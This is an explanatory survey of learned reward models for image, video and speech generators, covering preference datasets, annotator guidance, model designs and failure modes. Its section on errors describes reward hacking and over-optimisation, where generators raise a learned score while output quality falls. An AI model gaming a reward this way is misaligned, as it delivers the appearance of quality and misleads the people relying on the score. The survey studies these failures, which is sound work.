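# Learned reward models for image, video and speech generation: how they are built, what they favour and how they fail

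## What is a reward model for images, video and speech?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a generated image, video or speech recording, usually with its prompt, and returns a numerical score. The score is meant to predict how much people would like the output. Asking people is slow and costs money, so developers use the scores instead, both to choose among finished outputs and to train the generator.

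Such a network is needed because of how image generators learn. Most today are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. In training, the developer mixes a random amount of noise into a captioned image and has the generator estimate that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. (A flow model instead learns a velocity, the straight-line direction between noise and image, but its loss is also a squared error.) To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and the user's prompt, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it, often a few dozen times, until a clean image remains. Video generators do much the same with many frames at once. Some speech generators use diffusion or flow, and others are language models that produce sound piece by piece.

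This procedure doesn't use viewers' judgements. A network achieves a low loss by imitating its training images, whatever those images are like. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as good low-level fidelity with little supervision over meaning or taste. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that noisy web data seldom reflect consistent human preferences or the finer constraints of physics. Users' prompts also differ from the captions in the training set, and *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connects this mismatch with familiar faults such as miscounted objects and distorted limbs.

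Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that objectives closer to exact likelihood, which fit the training data more closely, tend to produce worse-looking images. Careful prompting has limits too. In their example, captions hardly ever mention file size, so no prompt can reliably ask for an image that compresses well, but a reward for small files is easy to define. Beauty is harder to define, so people try to learn a reward for it from examples.

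### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard unit of data is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. Some datasets also allow ties. The alternative is to ask people for ratings. Speech researchers have done this for decades with the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a recording, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. But different groups of listeners use the scale differently, so a 3.8 from one test may not equal a 3.8 from another (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *From Scores to Preferences*). Preference pairs are standard because comparisons avoid this problem.

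To get from pairs to a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of this loss over all the pairs:

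loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the network gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is σ(0.8), or 69%. If the person did pick A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If they picked B, which the network gave a 31% chance, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. A training step moves the scores further apart if the person picked A and closer together if they picked B. The effect on the scores is more than twice as strong if they picked B, because the slope of the loss equals the probability that the network gave to the image the person did not pick.

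The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves the prediction at 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero point of the score is arbitrary for each prompt. If a picture of a castle scores 1.2 for one prompt and a picture of a dog scores 0.9 for another, the comparisons behind the scores give no reason to call the castle the better picture. Comparing two generators on the same list of prompts is safer, because the arbitrary levels cancel. The same text stresses that scores for outputs unlike anything in the labelled data are extrapolations.

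The formula also gives each output a single score for everyone, so it can't distinguish people who waver from people who disagree with each other. A predicted 69% preference for A could come from a population in which each person picks A 69% of the time, or from one in which 69 people in every hundred always pick A and the other 31 always pick B.

Some reward models fit ratings directly instead of learning from preference pairs. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used no preference labels. They trained a network to tell 500 images, which someone had chosen as examples of the desired quality, from a generator's ordinary output, and used the network's confidence as the reward.

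### What developers do with the score

The score has five main uses.

- Filtering training data: before training begins, developers score the candidate images and discard the low scorers.
- Ranking models: researchers run several generators on the same prompts and compare the average scores.
- Best-of-n selection: the system generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
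- Noise optimisation: the generator stays unchanged, and the system adjusts its starting noise by gradient steps until the output scores higher.
- Policy optimisation: developers change the generator's weights so that its outputs earn a higher reward, usually with a KL penalty, a term that charges the generator for moving its output distribution away from that of the reference model, the frozen generator from before.

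Filtering is the least visible of these and possibly the most far-reaching. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the makers of Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, filtered their training data with an automatic aesthetic predictor. Filtering can also let one reward model shape another. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gathered photographs to represent high quality and kept the top tenth of each category by aesthetic score, 57,759 images in all. Its new reward model learned from a collection that included these images, and photographs that the older predictor undervalued were less likely to be among them.

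The scores have a decent record of ranking generators. Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators by average ImageReward score, and the order matched that of human judges exactly. FID, an older statistic that compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the human order. The comparison was a little uneven because the FID figures came from a different set of prompts, on which ImageReward's own correlation fell to 0.77. Six generators is also a small sample, and the judges were the researchers themselves.

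Speech developers now also use reward models in place of human judges. *M5-TTS* (2026) presents a small speech generator and compares it with a rival using an in-house reward model trained on about 100,000 human preference pairs. The new system won 264 of 311 comparisons. Swapping the order in which the model received the two recordings changed the winner in 23 of the 311. That is too few to alter the overall result, but a preference between two recordings should not depend on their order.

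Best-of-n selection also works if the scoring model is good. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) generated many images per prompt and used different scoring models to pick the best. Human raters preferred the image picked by PickScore, the paper's own reward model, to the generator's plain output 71% of the time, and to the image picked by an aesthetic predictor 85% of the time. The gap suggests that selecting with a poor scoring model may be worse than not selecting at all.

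### From CLIP to vision-language models

The first automatic scores for generated images were by-products of CLIP, a 2021 model built to match images with captions by embedding both in one space. Researchers used the similarity between a prompt and an image to measure how well the image fitted the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor of 2022 is a linear model on top of CLIP's image embeddings, fitted to human ratings from 1 to 10, about 176,000 of them according to Black and colleagues. It does not use the prompt. The images people rated highest were mostly artworks.

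In 2023 several groups found that these scores predicted users' choices poorly. Wu and colleagues used choices from a public chat server where users typically picked one of four images. CLIP identified the chosen image 33% of the time and the aesthetic predictor 31%, compared with 26% for random guessing. When Kirstain and colleagues had users choose between two images, the aesthetic predictor did no better than chance.

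The remedy was to train on the choices themselves. Wu's group fine-tuned CLIP into the Human Preference Score (HPS) in March 2023. ImageReward, built on a related image-and-text model called BLIP, followed in April, and PickScore in May. By June, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) had a dataset of 798,090 choices. Both HPS and PickScore predicted users' choices slightly better than human annotators did, which Kirstain's group called superhuman. That is less impressive than it sounds, as they partly concede, because the annotators were guessing what a stranger had wanted from a prompt and were not very good at it. They scored 68% and PickScore 70.5%, on a scale where chance gives 57% because of the way it credits ties.

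These models are old by the standards of the field, but *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still counts PickScore, ImageReward and HPS among the widely used ones. Newer designs start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input. *RewardDance* (2025) traces a progression from fine-tuned CLIP models, to VLMs with an added layer that outputs a number, to models that give their judgement in words or word probabilities. HPSv3, from August 2025, uses the added layer and was trained on more than a million comparisons. A VLM can also answer explicit questions about an output, such as whether the picture contains two dogs, and a score computed from such answers is called a rubric reward.

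Video and speech researchers adopted the same methods. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) introduced a reward model based on 182,000 human annotations, with separate scores for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. In speech, the earlier networks MOSNet (2019) and UTMOS (2022) predict a recording's mean opinion score. Cao and colleagues converted several collections of old ratings into preference pairs and trained a Bradley–Terry model on them. It picked the better recording in 80% of test pairs, against 68% for UTMOS. In *GSRM* (February 2026), Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues used a speech reward model to train a conversational speech system by reinforcement learning, as image researchers had done with image generators about three years earlier.

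### Three kinds of error

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about language models, sorts problems by the stage at which they arise: collecting human feedback, fitting the reward model, and training against it. This classification also works well for images, video and speech. It is useful to know before looking at the evidence, because a fix for one kind of error may do nothing for another.

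A reward model's score may reproduce a bias of the people who labelled its training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found gender and racial preferences in the datasets used to train HPS and PickScore. The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on pairs held back from training, cannot expose such a bias, because the held-back labels share it and a model that reproduces it is marked correct. It is hard to trace a given bias to the labels, however, because it might equally have come from the prompts, the generators that supplied the images, or the architecture of the reward model.

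A score may also fail to reflect something that people notice. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reward models an image with one true and one false caption and checked which caption scored higher. On a test of simple positions, such as whether one object is above another, ImageReward scored the true caption higher 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They attribute this to the fact that the two images in an ordinary preference pair differ in style, flaws and content at once, so a network can predict many of the choices from looks alone. If so, collecting more pairs of the same sort may not help much.

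The remaining kind of error appears when a generator finds outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. A reward model that is accurate on nearly everything a generator ordinarily makes can still be wildly inaccurate on outputs the generator almost never makes, because it scores those by extrapolation. Choosing the best of a handful of ordinary outputs will seldom reach such cases. Noise optimisation and policy optimisation may reach them, because they change the output in whatever direction raises the score.

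Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a feature that the reward model scores highly but the user did not want. Over-optimisation means continuing to train while the learned reward rises but quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Mode collapse is a loss of variety, so that different prompts or noise samples give nearly the same output. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* warns that people may see a marked drop in video quality while its own reward model still gives high scores. It attributes this to the score being differentiable, which provides a gradient showing how to change the video to raise the score.

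The effect can appear without any retraining. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, steered a diffusion model during generation with the gradient of PickScore. The images looked the same when the steering was weak and were spoiled by the artefacts when it was strong, and a good setting in between was hard to find.

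## Whose preferences are in the training data?

A reward model learns from people's judgements, so it matters who those people were, which pictures they saw and what instructions they had. Six collections matter most for images; video and speech have their own. Three date from 2023: ImageRewardDB (Xu and colleagues), Pick-a-Pic (Kirstain and colleagues) and HPDv2, the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added MHP in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, and Ma and colleagues (2025) released HPDv3 with their reward model HPSv3. The largest collection comes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare image generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on its votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*.

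Several of these datasets draw on the same sources. DiffusionDB is a public archive of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the resulting images. JourneyDB is a similar archive for Midjourney, a commercial generator. COCO is a set of captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

| Dataset | Pairs | Prompts and images | Who judged | Their task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 136,892 | Prompts and images from DiffusionDB | Annotators hired through an annotation company | Rank images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
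| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 583,747 in the first version | Users' own prompts; Stable Diffusion models and a variant | The same users | Click on the image they personally prefer, or declare a tie |
| HPDv2 (2023) | 798,090 | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, COCO captions; nine generators and COCO photographs | 57 contractors | Rank images by appeal and match to the prompt, with image quality first |
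| MHP (2024) | 918,315 | DiffusionDB, two other prompt collections, GPT-4; nine generators | 198 crowd workers, including inspectors | Rate aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality from 1 to 5 |
| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | HPDv2 and JourneyDB prompts, photo captions, Midjourney prompts; 16 generators and photographs | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair; Midjourney users for their own images | Choose the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and match |
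| Arena votes (2025–26) | About 5 million | Visitors' own prompts; more than 100 generators | The same visitors | Pick the image they prefer |

The amount of human judgement behind each pair varies between datasets. In HPDv2's training set, one person ranked four images at a time, and each ranking yielded six pairs. Each Pick-a-Pic pair comes from a single click, while three people rated each pair in MHP.

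### Users and paid annotators

In Pick-a-Pic and on Arena, people judge pictures that they asked for themselves. A Pick-a-Pic user typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the one they preferred. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. Unlike hired annotators, these users don't have to guess what the prompt's author wanted.

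Kirstain and colleagues recruited through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, which gave them less control over who took part. The training pairs in the first version of the dataset come from 4,375 people, an average of 133 pairs each. According to *Human Preference Score v2*, prompts that appear more than 50 times are under 5% of the distinct prompts but account for 35% of the examples. PickScore's training compensates by giving repeated prompts less weight. A second version of the dataset is larger, with 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts by the count in *FestDPO* (2026).

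Arena collects its votes in much the same way. A visitor enters a prompt, receives an image from each of two generators and picks one without knowing which generator made it. The site uses the votes to rank the generators. Ban and colleagues, who work for the company behind Arena, used votes from 16 April 2025 to 7 June 2026. Before training, they removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. They don't define "careless" or "low-quality", so outsiders can't tell how many votes they dropped or whether voters with unusual taste counted as careless. Visitors vote on images made for their own prompts, so each pair normally gets only one vote and agreement between voters can't be measured.

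The other datasets rely mainly on hired annotators who judged outputs for strangers' prompts. Papers often call these annotators experts, which can be misleading. A comparison table in *Human Preference Score v2* lists HPDv2's contractors as experts, but the text describes them as average annotators with no special training in art. The "human experts" whom PickScore outperformed were friends and colleagues of Kirstain's team. The guidance for both ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 mentions machine translation of the prompts and advises annotators to search online for terms they don't know. Some judgements about whether a picture fits its prompt therefore come from people who had to look up part of the prompt.

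The prompts are biased too. About 15% of those in DiffusionDB name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention ArtStation, a portfolio site for digital artists. ChatGPT stripped such words from the prompts in HPDv2, which made them easier to read but also removed some of what users had asked for. One user wanted the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the manner of two named artists, and the rewritten prompt asks only for a regal depiction of her. Annotators who see that version can't mark a picture down for having the wrong style, so they judge style by their own taste. For MHP, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 14,300 of the 66,389 prompts to add rare subjects.

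### Instructions to annotators

Annotators often have to choose between an image that fits the prompt and one that looks better, and their written guidance usually favours looks. For ImageRewardDB, fidelity (roughly, realistic and well-formed objects) and harmlessness normally outweigh the match to the prompt, unless one image matches clearly better and is only slightly worse in other ways. Under HPDv2's guidance, annotators should choose the more attractive and realistic image even if the other fits the prompt better, and decide by fit only when the two are about equally appealing. In one of its examples, where the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, a clean picture in which the horns have turned into elf ears ranks above a blurry one with structural faults. HPDv3's instructions to annotators include "do not only consider the text and image correlation".

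So when a reward model scores an attractive image higher even though it ignores part of the prompt, the model may be reproducing its labels correctly. Collecting more labels under the same guidance would not fix this. MHP's annotators rated the match to the prompt separately, so a developer can avoid the problem by using only those ratings.

ImageRewardDB's definition of harm includes psychological discomfort, so a well-made horror image could rank below a tamer one that fits the prompt less well. Even short phrases can affect people's choices. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that the wording of the question changed how strongly people favoured attractive faces.

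### How HPDv3 was made

Ma and colleagues went furthest in pursuing agreement when they built HPDv3. They first collected images from three sources. They ran newer generators on HPDv2's prompts. They also gathered photographs, had a VLM caption them and generated images from the captions, so that annotators could compare generated pictures with real ones. To select the photographs, they fitted their own aesthetic predictor to 20,000 newly annotated images, because they found that the open LAION predictor strongly favoured oil paintings. The third source was 331,955 Midjourney images, collected along with the choices of the users who had requested them.

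Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs and reached 80% agreement. Each candidate annotator then judged 20 of those pairs, drawn at random, and had to match the artists' choice on at least 16.

The test excludes almost everyone who doesn't look at the pictures, since someone who guessed would pass about 0.6% of the time. But it also selects for people who share the artists' taste. A careful person whose preferences match the artists' on 70% of pairs would pass only 24% of the time.

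Between 9 and 19 of the successful candidates voted on each pair. According to the paper, a label required 90% agreement among them. A 95% threshold determined which annotated pairs were used to train HPSv3, but it applied to a "confidence" score, which is not simply the share of votes. In one published example, eight of nine annotators (89%) chose the same image, and the confidence was 0.98. Neither the entry test nor the thresholds applied to the Midjourney choices.

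Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, and they take the difference as proof of better annotation. This inference is doubtful for two reasons. The 76.5% is below both thresholds, so it presumably includes pairs that the filter later removed. The 59.9% is also hard to reconcile with *Human Preference Score v2*, which reports agreement between annotators for all 45 pairings of HPDv2's image sources. The lowest is 61.6%, and the simple average is 78%. The two papers' figures must measure different things or come from different images, which may explain much of the gap of nearly 17 points between HPDv3 and HPDv2.

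Of the annotators, 89% were between 18 and 40, and the largest group, 39%, were aged 21 to 30. Women made up 56%. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage, saying it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". HPDv2's contractors were also young, since only 7 of the 57 were 35 or older.

### Is disagreement noise or taste?

Most of these teams treated disagreement as a fault. Xu and colleagues rejected candidates who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a saying about how differently people see the same work, but they disqualified annotators who departed too far from the majority. They averaged the three judgements on each pair, so the label could still reflect a split vote. The HPDv2 team was less strict and sometimes hired people with low test scores who could explain their choices.

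Supporters of filtering argue that people misclick, get tired and hesitate between similar pictures, and that a network trained on those votes learns their errors. Critics such as Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that HPDv3's entry test and 95% filter discard disagreement, which is where unusual tastes would show up. They also cite the team behind the generator Flux Krea, who argued that averaging people's tastes produces a compromise that pleases nobody.

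An invented example shows why the argument is hard to settle. Suppose that 80% of people prefer a bright picture to a dark one and 20% reliably prefer the dark one. If ten people vote and the filter demands 90% agreement, the pair survives only when at most one of the ten prefers the dark picture, which happens 38% of the time. The surviving label then favours the bright picture. With unfiltered single votes, one label in five would favour the dark picture, and the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest when the bright picture scored 1.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 4). Filtering removes the minority's preference from the labels, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the reward model learns an exaggerated version of the majority's preference.

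Suppose instead that everyone prefers the bright picture and that 20% of the votes are mistakes. The vote counts are the same as before, but this time the filter has worked perfectly. We can tell the two cases apart only if we know whether the same people keep dissenting in the same direction.

The defenders have some indirect evidence. In HPDv2's test set, agreement was 93% when images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 were compared with those from a much weaker generator, but only 65% when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Much of the disagreement may therefore be hesitation between images of similar quality, although those are also the cases in which taste can matter most. Xu and colleagues found that a single annotator matched a researcher's choice 65% of the time and the majority of annotators did so 73% of the time, which suggests that pooling votes removes some noise.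 However, their table also shows single annotators agreeing with each other 65% of the time but with the majority only 54% of the time, which is difficult to explain.

Ma and colleagues also trained the same network on different datasets. It predicted 70.6% of held-back choices by Pick-a-Pic users when trained on Pick-a-Pic alone, and 72.8% when trained on the full HPSv3 mix. So adding high-agreement pairs did not, on average, make the network worse at predicting individual users' choices. But the full mix was also larger and more varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. A fair test would train on the same pairs with and without filtering.

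The critics' case is weaker on evidence. Guo and colleagues infer from the filter's design that unusual tastes were lost, but they did not examine the discarded votes. They found that HPSv3 gives low scores to deliberately unattractive images even when the prompt asks for them, but the instructions or the choice of images could also explain this. They also overstate the filter's coverage when they write that only pairs above 95% confidence entered training. Of the 1.52 million pairs in the HPSv3 mix, about 620,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and Midjourney and never went through the filter.

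Arena's votes provide some evidence that filtering for agreement isn't necessary. Ban and colleagues trained reward models on different numbers of votes and used each one to train the same generator. A VLM compared images from each trained generator with the original generator's images. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had learned from about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set, which they put at 5.6 million in this experiment. Many single votes can evidently make up for a lot of noise. This doesn't show that the reward model serves people with unusual tastes, since a majority can outvote them in unfiltered data too.

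Data on individual annotators could help show whether their disagreements reflect taste or noise. HPDv2 was collected without recording which annotator made each choice, so nobody can now check whether some annotators consistently disagreed with the rest. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit a personal reward to each of the 631 most active users and tests each reward on 50 held-out choices. If a personal reward predicts when a user will depart from the general preference, that departure is taste and not noise. Until someone applies such a test to the votes that a filter discards, it is safest to read a score like HPSv3's as leaning towards what nearly everyone in a fairly young group of annotators would choose.

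### What audits found in the data

The most serious finding comes from an audit called Concept2Concept, cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain and colleagues, who built the dataset, had blocked prompts that contained phrases from a list, banned users who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe images, and removed those users' data before release. They acknowledged that some unsafe images remained and planned to reduce the number in later versions. These safeguards applied to prompts and accounts, and a list of phrases cannot catch an illegal image whose prompt contains none of them.

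HPDv2's makers had more control because they generated the images themselves. They dropped prompts that an automatic filter rated as unsafe, then applied the stricter safety checker from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator. These filters do not address the racial and gender preferences mentioned earlier.

Faults in a public dataset can spread because later teams reuse it. HPSv3's training mix includes 350,000 pairs drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic. Researchers were still using both versions of Pick-a-Pic in autumn 2026, the first in *Personalize at Test Time* and the second in *FestDPO*.

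## How does a reward model turn an image and a prompt into a score?

Nearly every image reward model starts from a network built to match pictures with captions, answer questions about pictures, or generate them. Developers then fit this network to human preferences. Reward models differ in which network they start from and how they turn its output into a number. These choices determine how much compute scoring takes and whether a gradient can pass from the score back to the image. Noise optimisation and some forms of policy optimisation require this gradient.

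### CLIP and BLIP: scores from similarity

PickScore and HPSv2, the reward model of *Human Preference Score v2*, keep CLIP's structure. One encoder turns the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns the image into a vector of the same length. The score is

s(prompt, image) = T × (prompt vector · image vector).

The dot stands for the inner product, which is larger the more closely the vectors point the same way, and T is a learned scaling factor. Unmodified CLIP computes the same quantity. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoders so that images score higher when people prefer them, as well as when they match the prompt.

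For a pair of images A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

p(A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^s(A) gives σ(s(A) − s(B)), so this is the Bradley–Terry model in another notation, with the same loss. Kirstain and colleagues also train on ties by labelling each image one half, which makes the loss for a tie lowest when the two scores are equal.

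The similarities vary little, so small differences matter. If T is 100 and two images have similarities of 0.28 and 0.27, their scores are 28 and 27, and the predicted probability that the first is preferred is σ(1), or 73%. HPSv2's published ranking of generators multiplies similarities by 100, and its averages for animation prompts range only from 23.3 to 28.2.

These models take little compute to train. PickScore took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. Both models trained for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, which is less than one pass through either dataset. Scoring also takes little compute, because each encoder runs once and a system can reuse an image's vector with any number of prompts. However, these models combine the prompt and the image only in the final inner product. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)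 attributes their difficulty with complex prompts partly to CLIP's tendency to treat a caption as a bag of words, with little regard for how the words relate.

ImageReward combines the image and text features before computing a score. It uses BLIP, in which the text features draw on the image features through cross-attention, which weighs different parts of the image for each word. A small network then turns the combined features into one number. The model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs in a ranking. Xu and colleagues found that it overfitted quickly, so they froze some of BLIP's layers. On ImageReward's own test set, a version built on BLIP and trained on about 1,000 prompts picked the preferred image 63.1% of the time, while one built on CLIP needed about 8,000 prompts to reach 63.0%.

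The reward model of Liu and colleagues, trained on 500 chosen images instead of preference pairs, consists of only CLIP's image encoder followed by a small network. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't penalise an attractive image for not matching the prompt. To get more training data, Liu and colleagues score new generator outputs and add the best as positive examples, labelling the image ranked r with e^(−αr), where the constant α sets how fast the label falls with rank.

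Gradients can pass through all of these models because each score is a smooth function of the pixels. Xu and colleagues used these gradients to train a generator directly on ImageReward's score.

### A vision-language model with a scalar head

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters that processes the image and prompt together. A small network called a scalar head converts Qwen2-VL's internal features into a score.

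Ma and colleagues also changed the loss. Instead of one number per image, HPSv3 outputs two, a mean m and a spread s, and treats the score as a random draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with that mean and spread. The predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all the scores that the two images might have:

P(A preferred to B) = ∬ σ(a − b) N(a; m_A, s_A) N(b; m_B, s_B) da db.

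Here N(a; m_A, s_A) is the height of A's bell curve at score a, and likewise for B. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the image people preferred.

Suppose the means are 3 for A and 1 for B. If both spreads are close to zero, the formula reduces to σ(2), and the predicted preference for A is 88%. It falls to 82% if each image has a spread of 1, and to 67% if each has a spread of 3. As the spreads grow further, it approaches 50%, because a random draw for B then exceeds a random draw for A almost half the time.

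A wide spread lowers the loss when the model favours the wrong image and raises it when the model favours the right one. If the annotators chose B, the loss is 2.13 with no spread and 1.10 with a spread of 3. If they chose A, the same spread raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.40. Training therefore widens the spread for images on which people's choices are hard to predict. A plain Bradley–Terry model could also predict a 67% chance that people prefer A, by placing the two scores 0.7 apart, but HPSv3 can keep an image's mean score high while making every prediction about that image less confident.

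The new loss helped only a little. With the same VLM, switching from the ordinary loss to the new one raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on the HPDv3 test set and from 85.3% to 85.4% on HPDv2's. Accuracy rose more on the Pick-a-Pic test set, from 70.6% to 72.8%, but that set has only 500 examples, so the gain is about eleven more correct answers. A larger gain there would make sense, since the filter on HPDv3 had already removed most of the disagreement that the spread is meant to account for.

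The size of the VLM mattered far more. On the HPDv3 test set, a version built on CLIP scored 63.5%, one built on a two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 66.3%, and the full model scored 76.9%. On the other three test sets, the smaller VLM did slightly worse than CLIP, so switching to a VLM does not always improve results. The full model also took much more compute to train, using 48 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

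Zhou and colleagues' LLaVA-Reward has a different kind of head. In most VLMs, each token (a piece of text or image) can draw only on the tokens before it. If the image comes first, its features can't adapt to the prompt, and much of the visual detail is lost by the last layers. LLaVA-Reward connects the features of the final token, which has the whole input before it, back to the image features from before the language layers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on MJ-Bench, a collection of image pairs grouped by the kind of fault they test, this extra connection raised accuracy, with ties counted, from 39.7% to 55.2% on safety and from 87.3% to 91.1% on visual flaws, but lowered it from 68.2% to 66.1% on fit to the prompt.

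LLaVA-Reward is built on Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters, most of which stay frozen during training. Each aspect, such as safety or fit to the prompt, has its own small add-on network, and developers can swap these networks without retraining the rest.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a loss that drops the assumption of a single scale. The model gives each image two numbers, (u, v), and the predicted preference for A over B is σ(u_B v_A − u_A v_B), up to a scaling factor. Under this rule A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, which is impossible if every image has one score. Accuracy on MJ-Bench's test of fit to the prompt rose from 65.2% to 66.1%. But the rule can only compare images, so it can't supply the single reward that most generator training needs. Gradients pass through the ordinary versions of LLaVA-Reward and HPSv3.

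### The probability of "yes"

A VLM produces text by giving every possible next token a probability. Generative scoring uses this directly: the developer asks a question and takes the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier scorers such as VQAScore already did this to measure how well an image fits its prompt. *RewardDance* applies the method to comparisons. Its reward is

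r(x₁, x₂, y, i) = P("yes" | x₁, x₂, y, i),

where x₁ and x₂ are two images, y is the prompt and i is an instruction. The instruction lists criteria, such as whether the right objects and style are present, and asks whether image 2 is better than image 1.

The pairwise form of reward model needs a second image to compare against. RewardDance generates several images for the prompt, has the reward model compare them, and keeps a winner as the reference. The reward for a new image is then the probability that it beats the reference. Better references improved the trained generator, which scored 83.6 out of 100 for fit to the prompt, as judged by people, when the references were the best two of 16 images, and 80.6 when they were the worst two.

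The pairwise form doesn't guarantee that the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to one, as they should. The score also has meaning only relative to the reference.

In the pointwise form, the VLM receives one image and its prompt and judges whether the image meets a high standard. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs, plus a small extra term that pushes the answer towards "yes" for the preferred image and "no" for the rejected one. This form takes less compute, and RewardDance uses it to choose between candidates during generation.

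RewardDance is also trained to give reasons for its verdicts, using examples written by a stronger VLM. One reason in the training data is that the prompt asks for a dog with white ears and image 1 shows black ones. Some examples put the verdict first and others put the reasons first. When RewardDance trains a generator, it uses the verdict-first format and takes the probability of "yes" without having the VLM write reasons. The reasons therefore affect the score only through what the VLM learned from them in training. Even so, the generator's score for fit to the prompt rose from 81.6 to 83.6 when the reward model had been trained on reasons.

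*RewardDance* argues that a scalar head wastes some of what a VLM has learned, because the VLM was trained to predict tokens, not to output scores. The argument has some force, but the two designs are more similar than it suggests. A simple scalar head outputs a weighted sum of the VLM's final features. If nearly all the probability falls on "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is σ(z_yes − z_no), where each z is also a weighted sum of those features. The generative version differs mainly in starting from weights that the VLM has already learned, and its measured benefit is correspondingly small. When the team trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with pointwise rewards, it scored 70.8 with a scalar head and 71.6 with the probability of "yes". Adding a reference image raised the score to 73.0. For Seedream 3.0, the company's own generator, the three scores were 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6.

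RewardDance's training relies on passing gradients through the probability of "yes". If the VLM wrote its reasons first, a gradient could not pass through the choice of words, and each score would take much longer. In Zhou and colleagues' timings, three systems that write out their judgements took between 0.85 and 7.01 seconds per image. Two others that use a token's probability took 0.26 and 2.81 seconds, and LLaVA-Reward took 0.35 seconds.

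The largest RewardDance model, with 26 billion parameters, picked the preferred image in 80.9% of more than 4,000 pairs drawn from the ImageReward and HPS datasets. The team drew its own sample, so the figure cannot be compared with results on the standard test sets.

### Scores built from many questions

None of the designs described so far shows why one image scored higher than another. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by breaking human preference for an image into 61 yes/no questions. Many of these cover the same quality at different levels. The questions on clarity, for example, are whether the image is very clear, clear, not blurry and not completely blurry. An image of ordinary clarity gets a "yes" on the last two only.

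The team hired annotators to answer such questions about 48,000 images, which gave three million answers, and fine-tuned a VLM called CogVLM2 to give the same answers. The reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁,

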